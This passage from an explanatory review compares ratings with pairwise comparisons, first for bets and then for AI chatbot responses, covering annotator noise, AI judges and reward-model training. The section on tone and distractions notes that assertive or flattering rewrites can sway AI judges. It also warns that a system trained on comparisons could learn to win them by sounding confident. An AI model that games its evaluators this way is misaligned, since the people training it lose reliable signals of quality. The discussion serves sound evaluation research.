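The model roughly predicted the results when people answered with a probability. When they answered with an amount of money, it predicted about as many non-standard reversals as standard ones, but people hardly ever made non-standard ones. Collins and James conclude that noise explains the reversals that remain with probabilities, and that answering in money adds something the model leaves out.

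The model's successes are weaker evidence than its failure, because the researchers estimated the model from the same answers they used to test it. In the second and fourth rows, each pair of bets also allowed only one kind of reversal, so the imbalance there depends partly on the choice of pairs. The third row is the best comparison with prices because both kinds of reversal were possible. They were about equally common.

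People whose responses were noisier in one task tended to be noisier in the others, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.64. But someone who seemed cautious when choosing was no more likely than anyone else to seem cautious when stating prices or probabilities. This fits poorly with an account that treats attitude to risk as the stable part of a person and noise as whatever disturbs it. However, the study had only 60 people and imprecise estimates, so it could have missed a weak relationship between attitudes to risk across tasks.

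The methods that agreed better with choices did not rank bets more accurately. Some bets offered the same prize with different chances of winning, so people should always have valued the one with the better chance more highly. Averaged over the comparisons that Collins and James list, people got the order wrong about 18% of the time when they stated sums, 24% when they started with a sum and stated a probability, and 33% when they stated a chance of winning $80. Two methods can agree because they share a bias, so agreement alone doesn't show that either measures true values.

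### Whether practice uncovers a preference or creates one

Neither of these experiments tests Plott's account properly, because people repeated their answers without seeing the consequences. According to Slovic, reversals survived in an experiment by Knez and Smith where people could trade the bets, and in one by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien that took money from people whose prices and choices were inconsistent. But Chu and Chu, and later Cox and Grether, eliminated the reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

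Braga notes that in some experiments with repetition and feedback, the two kinds of reversal became about equally common. The discovery account predicts this, because practice should remove a bias but leave some random mistakes. The result is also a problem for models that explain the usual imbalance by random variation in preferences, since they offer no obvious reason why feedback would remove the imbalance.

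However, people can learn to be consistent without learning what they want. Someone who loses money whenever their prices contradict their choices can follow a rule that makes the two agree. Someone who sees the market price after each round may move their own price toward it. A better test would put similar people in markets with different starting prices. If they ended up valuing the bet equally, that would suggest they had discovered something about their own tastes. If their values stayed close to the prices they had seen, the market would have helped create those values.

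Making a series of choices may also change how people think. Loomes and Pogrebna describe two experiments by Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce, who worked out what bets were worth to people by adjusting a sure sum after each choice. In the first experiment, the purpose of the questions was easy to see, and the usual imbalance persisted for two of the four pairs of bets. Adding unrelated questions and using a less obvious procedure reduced the imbalance further, although only 21 people took part. The researchers suspected that people who realized what the questions were for had started to think about values instead of just choosing.

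Lists of choices have a related problem. People can quickly go down a list of sums and mark where they would switch from the bet to the money, but where they switch depends partly on the range of sums and the order of the rows. This would be surprising if choices simply revealed a stored value.

### A consistent bias with or without a true value

Researchers can separate bias from noise by asking the same questions repeatedly. If the gap between prices and choices disappears when they take the median of many answers, noise caused it. If the gap remains and is larger than the variation in each person's answers, at least one method must be biased relative to the other. By this test, the large gap for L bets in Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment is mostly bias. Noise still matters, especially in experiments where people answer each question only once.

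The test doesn't show which method is wrong. People can correct a bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilograms too high because there is a weight to compare its readings with. For the L bet, the test gives only two averages, about £6.55 from repeated choices and about £18.32 from prices, and three explanations predict both. The bet may be worth about £6.55 to people, with pricing inflating it. It may be worth more, with choosing making people too cautious. People may also have one method for choosing and another for pricing, and no value that either method measures.

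Loomes and Pogrebna therefore say they are agnostic about true preference. They treat choices as the baseline only because most theories of decision-making start from comparisons between two options.

Differences between people provide some further evidence that pricing does not simply inflate a true value that also guides choice. If it did, people with high choice-based values should also state high prices, but for the L bet the rank correlation between the two was only 0.17. The correlation between the prices people gave to two different L bets was 0.92, so prices reflect something stable about each person, but it has little to do with what makes them choose the bet.

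This fits the idea that people construct an answer with a habitual method for each task. Someone who thinks people have true values could reply that the size of the bias also varies between people, and that these differences hide the underlying values. To support that reply, they would need to predict each person's bias without using the choices it is meant to explain. For example, they could estimate it from the prices a person gives for bets whose value to that person is beyond dispute.

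## Ratings and comparisons of AI responses

AI developers have people, and increasingly other AI models, judge their chatbots' responses. A judge can rate one response at a time, for instance from 1 to 7, or pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Like pricing bets and choosing between them, these tasks usually differ in evaluation mode as well as response mode. If both tasks reflect the same preference, the response with the higher rating should also be picked in the comparison.

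### The first systematic test

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first systematic test of this. The researchers used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the two responses in each pair and could call them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers. They also had GPT-3.5 do both tasks for about 42,000 pairs.

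The paper's main result is that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time, for both people and GPT-3.5. But this figure counts every pair that was a tie in one task and not in the other as a disagreement. The full results make it possible to break the figure down.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both tasks | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one task only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
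| Opposite verdicts | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite verdicts, as a share of pairs decided in both tasks | 34% | 38% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from ties, which are not reversals. People gave strictly opposite verdicts on 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs without a tie in either task. A third is still high, since the share would be about half if ratings and comparisons were unrelated.

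Ratings produced many ties partly because the workers gave about 80% of responses more than 4 out of 7, and often gave the top score. GPT-3.5's ties in comparisons came from the order of the responses. The researchers made the model pick a winner twice, once with the responses in each order, and recorded a tie if it changed its answer. This happened in 47% of comparisons, and it doesn't mean that the model found the responses equally good.

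### How much of the disagreement is noise

People also disagree with each other when they all do the same task. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's verdict on each pair with the majority verdict of the other three, counting half an agreement when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed fully on 40.6% of pairs and by half on 45.0%, which gives 63.1%. Ratings therefore agreed with comparisons about as much as a fourth worker agreed with the other three.

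The 60% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of the disagreement comes from the task. The task may still have made a difference. One person's answer is noisier than the combined answers of three, so two groups of three should agree with each other more often than a single worker agrees with a group.

Even the same person may not judge a comparison the same way twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The remaining 32% of the 75 comparisons aren't all reversals, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time.

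Some of these answers may not reflect any settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate a routine greeting or a simple factual answer may not care which version they get. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. People may be making up an answer on the spot, or they may use the scale differently. Asking the same person to rate the same content again would help distinguish these explanations.

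People can use the same rating scale very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgments from experts, whose average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. If a strict rater scores the better of two responses and a generous one scores the other, the worse response can get the higher score, as with jurors who think in different units of dollars. This may have contributed to the reversals that Bansal and colleagues found, because different workers could have rated the two responses in a pair. The experts' rankings were closer to the group's when they made comparisons (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

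With bets, the best evidence that reversals aren't just noise is that standard reversals far outnumber non-standard ones. That test can't be applied to AI responses, because "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels. Researchers would have to sort the pairs by some attribute, such as accuracy or level of detail, and check whether it counts for more in one task than in the other. Bansal and colleagues found that length had no clear effect on either ratings or comparisons. They also asked some workers to explain their answers, but the examples don't show that density consistently counts for more in one task. In one case, workers rated a dense response higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In another, workers chose a response for its density after others had marked it down for being dense.

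### Rating with both responses in view

Bansal and colleagues also tried a third task, in which people saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings ordered the responses differently from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Both tasks used the same scale, so a change of response mode can't explain the difference. Separate ratings and comparisons disagreed about as often (59.4%), which suggests that seeing the responses together matters more than the kind of answer.

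But this 58% also includes ties, and it has no baseline. Two groups who both rated each response separately would also have disagreed on many pairs, perhaps almost as many.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement with a different design. Their annotators saw a prompt and two responses, rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which they preferred and how strongly. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equally good. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference.

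The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly a matter of precision. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the combined preference still favored one of them 45.5% of the time. Another 7.4% of pairs showed no overall preference even though their ratings differed by at least a point. The researchers attribute these cases to annotators whose opposing preferences averaged out.

Evaluation mode plausibly explains why the two studies differ. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* saw both responses when rating and when comparing, whereas the workers in the main experiment by Bansal and colleagues rated each response alone and compared responses side by side. If seeing the other response changes which qualities people notice, ratings should match preferences in the first design but not in the second.

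However, the studies also differ in who answered. In the later one, the same person gave the ratings and the preference within minutes. Someone who has just rated two responses 4 and 2 is unlikely to choose the one rated 2, if only to avoid looking inconsistent. A person who misreads a response will also tend to judge it worse in both tasks, which makes the answers agree.

The later study also removed much of the noise. For each pair, the researchers kept only the three most similar preferences and averaged them. They dropped the pair if those three were too far apart, which happened 10% of the time. For example, preferences of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would leave −1, 2 and 3, so the pair would be dropped. This filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

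Averaging alone can raise a correlation substantially. Suppose that half of the variation in each person's ratings and preferences reflects real differences between responses and the rest is independent noise. A single rating and a single preference would have a correlation of 0.50, but averages of three ratings and three preferences would have a correlation of 0.75. Filtered averages can therefore have a correlation of 0.90 even when individual answers agree much less. This correlation also isn't directly comparable with a percentage of matching verdicts.

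A better test would randomly assign people to rate responses separately, rate them side by side, or choose between them, and would repeat some questions to measure noise. If reversals arise mainly from whether people see the responses separately or together, the side-by-side ratings should agree with the choices and not with the separate ratings.

Some developers still collect both ratings and comparisons. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes annotators who score each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then state a preference, with ties allowed. This design makes the scores and preferences likely to match, but it doesn't show that people would give the same scores if they saw each response alone, as most chatbot users do.

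### Each method favors its own model

Asking for ratings instead of comparisons can also change which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each new prompt, Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those from an older OpenAI model, either by comparing them or by rating each one. The table shows how much selection by each reward model raised Alpaca-7B's win rate against the OpenAI model, counting ties as half a win.

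| | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | +11.2 points | +4.3 points |
| Reward model trained on ratings | +5.3 points | +5.0 points |

When people compared responses, the reward model trained on comparisons led by a substantial 5.9 points, but when they rated responses, the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points, or about four of the 553 prompts. Because the second lead is so small, a more cautious conclusion is that training on comparisons had a clear advantage when people compared responses and none when they rated them. A developer who ran only one of these evaluations would have reached a different view of how much the training data mattered depending on which one they ran.

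### Ties and conflicts in AI judges

AI judges also use both methods. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, includes a prompt for a model to score a single response from 0 to 9 and another for it to score two responses together.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI judges' scores on a five-point scale conflicted with their comparisons. The rate was 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. It reached 59% for a small model trained to reason step by step. The researchers suspect that this model lost some of its ability to judge during training on mathematics.

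These rates combine true reversals with ties and effects of presentation order. Like the 60% figure for people, they count a pair as a conflict if the judge calls it a tie in one task and picks a winner in the other. The researchers also ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed.

Some of the conflicts arise because whole-number scores discard information. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% probability of deserving a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5. It gives another response a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. If only the most likely score counts, both responses get a 4. If the scores are averaged by probability, the first response gets 4.4 and the second gets 3.6. Using such averages on a 100-point scale lowered the conflict rate from 23% to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o.

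*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that tied scores can hide differences that a judge can detect when comparing responses directly. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so a finer scale does not help much if the judge doesn't use it. Across 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score 59.8% of the time, but called only 3.9% of pairs a tie when it compared them directly. Separate reference scores favored one response in 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, and GPT-5's direct comparisons picked that response 78.5% of the time.

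This experiment measured ties and accuracy, not reversals. It suggests that many of the one-sided ties in other studies are small but real preferences that the scores were too coarse to show. Comparisons don't always lead to better decisions, though. When the task was to find the best of four responses, scores did better once Landesberg accounted for the cost of comparing every pair. Newer judges may also need comparisons less. On a sample of 500 prompts, picking the response GPT-5.2 scored highest achieved 69% of the possible improvement over a random pick, compared with 21% for GPT-5 in the main test.

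### Verdicts on nearly equal responses

An AI judge can pick a winner between two responses even when it scores them almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good responses. Each model compared each pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times. The average scores of the two responses typically differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale. The judges still usually picked a winner, but on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair, and on one pair 56% did.

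This rate measures noise, since only the order of the responses changed between repeats of the question, and Yagubyan randomized it. Turning off the random sampling that models use to generate text cut the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. A comparison that contradicts a score gap of 0.2 points is weak evidence of a reversal, because a single score could easily be off by a point. The study is small and deliberately used close pairs.

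Close pairs can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency are often the least important for ranking AI systems, because the two responses are almost equally good. Consistently favoring the wrong kind of response matters more than being inconsistent on such pairs.

### Tone and other distractions

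Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features could sway AI judges. They first recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. On average, the rewritten response won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the responses, but only 9% when it scored them separately.

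These figures measure how easily each method can be manipulated, not how often scores and comparisons disagree, so the 26-point gap is not a rate of preference reversal. Some of the flips may also not have been mistakes, since politeness can make a response better.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They told judges to consider only whether a response followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both responses followed every instruction, a tie was the right answer, unlike in Landesberg's experiment. Judges gave these pairs equal scores 85–93% of the time but called them a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

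Tripathi and colleagues tested whether scores are hard to manipulate simply because they are insensitive to everything. They paired a response that followed all the instructions with one that broke some of them but sounded assertive. When the assertive response broke only one or two instructions, its tone sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons but barely changed the accuracy of scores. The scores therefore still reflected whether a response had followed the instructions.

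Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that comparisons increase AI judges' bias toward long-winded and authoritative responses. Their remedy is to have the judge reason about each response separately before comparing the two, which is similar to Hsee and Zhang's advice to the loudspeaker buyer. The method made comparisons more accurate on a test designed to mislead judges and outperformed separate scoring on ordinary prompts.

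Landesberg's results favor comparisons and those of Tripathi and colleagues favor scores, but they are compatible. Seeing two responses together makes small differences of any kind count for more. This helps when the responses differ mainly in quality, but hurts when someone has made the worse response sound more confident. That is a particular concern in training, because a system trained on comparisons could learn to win them by sounding confident.

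### Language models rating money together and alone

Marks and Vollberg (2026) test evaluation mode more directly in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked language models to rate, on a scale from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the sums in three ways: each in a separate prompt, one after another with their earlier answers in view, and all together.

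The researchers summarized the ratings with an exponent similar to the one in the contingent weighting model. An exponent of 1 means a sum ten times as large gets a rating ten times as strong.

| How the models saw the sums | Exponent | Effect of a sum ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.16–0.20 | Rating about 1.5 times as strong |
| With earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 2 to 4 times as strong |
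| All together | 0.87–0.98 | 7 to 10 times as strong |

This is close to the joint and separate value curves that Hsee and Zhang proposed for people. The models also gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses when they were shown one sum at a time, but this difference mostly disappeared or reversed when they were shown all the sums together. A second experiment with changes in stock prices gave similar exponents, so the result doesn't depend on the gambling scenario.

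Marks and Vollberg measured a change in the strength of ratings, not a reversal. Each fitted curve gives a higher rating to a gain of £12 than to a gain of £2. But such a change can produce a reversal when ratings are added together. With an exponent of 0.18, two separate gains of £2 have a combined score of 2 × 2^0.18 ≈ 2.3, which is higher than the score of 12^0.18 ≈ 1.6 for a single gain of £12. With an exponent of 0.93, the single gain scores higher, at 10.1 compared with 3.8.

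The same could happen when developers average a judge's scores over many prompts to compare two AI systems. If scoring responses separately compresses large differences, a system that is slightly better on most prompts could beat one that is far better on a few, and scoring the responses together could reverse the result. Marks and Vollberg did not test this, and ratings of money may behave differently from ratings of text. In their experiments, the models' ratings of sums of money did not reliably predict their choices between gambles better than the sums themselves did.

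## Training one reward model on ratings, comparisons and prices

A developer with both ratings and comparisons can train a single reward model on all of them. The model gives each response to a prompt one score, written r, and the developer then trains a chatbot to produce responses with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If ratings and comparisons reflect the same ranking, using both provides more evidence about it. If they reflect different rankings, the ranking the chatbot learns depends partly on how many of each the developer collected.

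### A loss for each kind of answer

Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce a loss, a number that is larger when the scores fit people's answers badly. Each kind of answer usually has its own loss:

- If someone gives response A a rating of s, the loss is (r(A) − s)².
- If someone picks A over B, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)).
- If someone would pay w to get A instead of B, the loss is (r(A) − r(B) − w)².

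The loss for comparisons comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking A over B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The probability of picking A is then 73%, and the loss is 0.31 if someone picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. If someone rates A at 4, the loss is 1. If someone would pay $3 to get A instead of B, the loss is 4, because the one-point difference in scores corresponds to only $1.

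Adding 10 to every score would change the loss for ratings but not the other two losses, which depend only on differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes this point about comparisons. Wang and colleagues explain why it matters in practice. Their model trained on ratings typically gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer could use it to discard every response below 3. Their best model, which finished its training on comparisons, gave test responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer can't tell whether a response that model scores at −5 is good without comparing it with other responses to the same prompt.

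Squared error on ratings also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning cutpoints that need not be evenly spaced. A response gets the top rating if its score, plus some noise, is above the highest cutpoint. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the model also learns. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses a loss based on the order of the ratings. All three methods let people use the scale unevenly, but still assume that an item with a higher score tends to get a higher rating.

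### One reward behind every answer

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general theory of how to combine different kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, even if the person never saw a list. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, has chosen to have it stop where it is instead of carrying on. The probability of choosing option c is

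P(c) = e^(β r(c)) ÷ (the sum of e^(β r) over all the options),

where r(c) is the reward of what the option leads to, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. To learn from several kinds of feedback, a developer multiplies together the probabilities of all the answers. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, but they all share the same r.

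Sharing r means assuming procedure invariance. Suppose the H bet's reward is 1 point higher than the L bet's. People will then choose the H bet 73% of the time if β is 1, 52% of the time if β is 0.1, and more than half the time for any positive β. If a researcher treats pricing as a series of noisy choices between a bet and different sums, as in Blavatskyy's model, the H bet must also have the higher median price. A shared r can therefore explain random disagreement between choices and prices, but not the gap in medians that Loomes and Pogrebna found for L bets. The hybrid model that health economists use also relies on procedure invariance.

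The theory can handle some conflicts by changing what an answer refers to. People tend to punish a robot for doing worse than they expected rather than for doing badly in absolute terms, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment as a choice of the expected behavior over the actual behavior. A low rating could work the same way if raters expect more from some responses than from others. But this helps only when researchers know what people are comparing a response with. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory won't fit every kind of feedback. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

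### When the mixture determines the ranking

Suppose again that people choose between the $10 H bet and the $100 L bet as if the prize had an exponent of 0.8, and set prices as if it had an exponent of 1.1. A developer could go wrong by training a reward model with only one exponent on a mixture of choices and prices.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the fitted exponent is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the data. If prices make up a share q, the exponent is

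0.8(1 − q) + 1.1q = 0.8 + 0.3q.

The L bet ranks first when the exponent is above about 0.97, which happens when q is above 0.17 ÷ 0.3, or about 57%.

| Share of prices in the data | Fitted exponent | Score of H bet | Score of L bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 4.91 | 3.32 |
| 25% | 0.875 | 5.83 | 4.69 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 6.93 | 6.62 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 7.43 | 7.60 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 9.79 | 13.21 |

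More data does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of choices and prices, the fitted exponent will be close to 0.95 whether there are a thousand answers or ten million, and more answers only make the estimate more precise. If 60% of the answers are prices, collecting more in the same proportion makes the developer more confident that the L bet is better, although most people would choose the H bet. A larger neural network doesn't help either, because it still gives each bet only one score.

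The 57% figure holds only if each price affects the fit as much as each choice. In a real fit, their influence depends on how noisy the answers are and on the units used for prices. Recording prices in cents instead of dollars makes their squared errors 10,000 times as large. If each price had as much influence as four choices, the ranking would flip once prices made up more than about 25% of the data.

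### What mixing has achieved

Several studies have found that mixed feedback improves reward models, but most of them used data that could not contain systematic reversals.

Wang and colleagues used real answers and tested their reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
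| Comparisons only, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then unweighted comparisons | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

They trained a model on ratings first and then on comparisons, instead of adding the two losses together. In the second stage, they multiplied the loss by up to 3 when annotators had a stronger preference. Moving the model's parameters further in the direction they had changed during this stage raised the score to 94.1. Unweighted comparisons did not improve on ratings alone, so the gain seems to come from information about how strong the preferences were, not simply from having two kinds of answer.

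The annotators had seen both responses when they rated them, and their ratings and preferences mostly agreed. The experiment therefore shows that ratings and preferences can complement each other when they are compatible, but not what happens when they conflict. RewardBench would also be a poor test of this, because it checks only which of two responses scores higher.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) studied six kinds of feedback in simulated tasks such as running and driving. A program generated all the feedback from one true reward. It rated behaviors by dividing the range of rewards into ten equal bands, and compared two behaviors by picking the one with the higher reward. Two behaviors could therefore get the same rating, but without added noise, the one that won the comparison could never get the lower rating. The researchers trained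 a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaged the results. For a simulated cheetah, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback, but for a simulated walker it did no better than a typical one.

Baur and colleagues instead learned one reward from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops, using a separate probability formula for each. On a scale where 100 is close to the best possible performance, their method scored 100 on one grid task, compared with 54.9 for averaging separate reward models. On a spacecraft-landing task, however, demonstrations alone did better than all four types of feedback combined.

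Baur and colleagues also tested the combined model with one kind of feedback faulty. On two grid tasks, it kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, but only 38–50% when demonstrations were. The faults were extra noise and wrong assumptions about how people respond. None of them made ratings consistently favor different behavior from comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that real feedback may contain systematic biases that their simulations leave out.

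Fageot and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, collecting both ratings and comparisons worked better than collecting either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons focused on those items. Ratings can be used to find the good items quickly, and comparisons to separate those that would all get top marks. But this result also comes from artificial data with one true score per item. A more demanding simulation would generate the ratings and comparisons from different rankings, as in the example with bets, and check which ranking the method learned.

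### The case for prices

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that comparisons are the wrong kind of data because they don't show how much an improvement matters. Suppose chatbot A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 points, while chatbot B has slightly better style on two others, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is much better overall.

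They prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always find the best chatbot. Suppose chatbot A is better on one prompt and chatbot B is better on another. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers A, while another cares more about the second and prefers B. Both agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they provide identical data. The algorithm must then pick the same chatbot for both developers, which will be wrong for one of them.

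The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people pick a response, but this doesn't solve the problem. Almost everyone would pick a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would infer that the two improvements are about equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency.

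Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. Each judgment took about 6–10% longer than a simple comparison. To make the annotators' answers comparable, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation.

The most direct test used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which chatbot they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on prices favored the preferred chatbot 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons. In a larger experiment, the two methods favored the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to pairs where people would pay more for the improvement, the figures were 56.7% for prices and 52.8% for comparisons. Training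 on prices did worse when responses differed only in style, as expected if it concentrates on larger improvements.

### Whether prices measure what matters

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, with enough prices, their method always finds the best chatbot. But the proof assumes that a stated price equals the difference in reward, and that every dollar is worth the same. The pricing experiments give reasons to doubt the first assumption.

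People in the classic experiments price each bet separately, but annotators in this design see both responses and price the improvement. They are therefore unlikely to prefer one response but put a higher price on the other. Dividing by each person's standard deviation also removes differences in units like those that made jury awards erratic.

The bigger risk is in comparing improvements across prompts, which is the main reason for collecting prices. In the road-safety problem, people gave lives much less weight when they filled in a missing number than when they chose. If pricing reduces the weight of safety in the same way, it will undervalue correcting a medical error compared with people's choices. Prices may also favor benefits that people already think of in terms of money. An annotator might offer more for travel advice that saves the user $200 than for a kinder reply to a grieving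 person, even if they think the kinder reply matters more.

People who price one improvement at a time may also ignore its size, as they did with the number of birds to save. An improvement priced at $5 doesn't necessarily matter five times as much as one priced at $1, even if money itself has a meaningful scale. Whitfill and Slocum argue that it does, because $5 is worth five times as much as $1.

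Annotators did not have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum say real payments would be ideal, but reversals with bets persisted even when real money was involved. The 90.3% figure is better evidence that their prices are useful, because it compares them with choices between whole chatbots. However, annotators stated their prices before they made these choices, so they may have decided by adding up the amounts.

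A developer could avoid the impossibility result without asking for prices. The result applies only to comparisons within a single prompt, so people could instead choose between packages of improvements, such as correcting one medical error or improving the style of two other conversations. The three-prompt experiment asked for such choices. These choices become harder as the packages grow, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone might need weeks to choose between two real chatbots. They also suggest inferring the strength of preferences from choices between lotteries, but this could introduce the distortions that affect the standard gamble in health.

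### Modeling the gap between answers

A developer who expects a conflict can give each kind of answer its own weight or its own bias term. A weight controls how much a kind of answer counts in the total loss. In the example with bets, halving the weight of prices would raise the share of prices at which the ranking flips from 57% to 72%. The result is still a blend, but the developer chooses the proportions instead of leaving them to the size of each dataset.

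The method Baur and colleagues propose needs no such weights, because it calculates how informative each answer is from that answer's probability formula. This handles differences in units and noise but does not remove bias, and a precise but biased kind of answer will have a lot of influence.

A bias term lets the answers differ systematically. Suppose the true reward has an exponent e, which choosing shifts by c and pricing shifts by d. The data give e + c = 0.8 and e + d = 1.1. The model can predict both choices and prices correctly, unlike the pooled model. But with three unknowns and only two equations, many values of e fit equally well.

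| Exponent of the reward (e) | Shift in choosing (c) | Shift in pricing (d) | Bet with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | +0.30 | H |
| 0.95 | −0.15 | +0.15 | H |
| 1.00 | −0.20 | +0.10 | L |
| 1.10 | −0.30 | 0 | L |

Collecting more choices and prices cannot determine which row is right. A developer who sets c to zero assumes that choices reveal the true reward. That assumption may be sensible, but the fit provides no evidence for it, because setting d to zero would fit just as well. To learn e from data, the developer would need some bets whose value to people is known independently. If people construct their preferences, such values may not exist.

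Bias terms are still useful for prediction. A developer who wants to predict what users will choose can include prices in the training data and then use the exponent for choices. Prices may carry information about attributes that also affect choices. The difficulty comes in deciding what to train the chatbot to maximize.

### Checking and changing the questions

To estimate a bias term, the developer needs both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. If people rate one set of responses and compare another, any difference between the results might come from the responses rather than the way people were asked. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same pairs, and found in early experiments that converting ratings into comparisons gave worse training data than asking for comparisons directly. Repeating some questions would help separate reversals from noise.

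Asking people the same question more than once can also show whether they have a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at how 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

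These errors did not cancel out. People with less consistent ratings also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing these people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining raters' verdicts are more accurate, because someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 will look consistent whether or not they read the prompts carefully.

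The study measures inconsistency across similar prompts and across repeated ratings of the same response. It does not compare response modes, so it can't show how often ratings and comparisons reverse. But Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the assumption behind bias terms that adding parameters to a noise model is enough. They argue that answers that reflect no preference need different treatment from answers that depend on the wording. They recommend excluding answers that reflect no preference or giving them less weight, and improving the questions whose answers depend on the wording. Whether this would lead to better reward models is still unknown.

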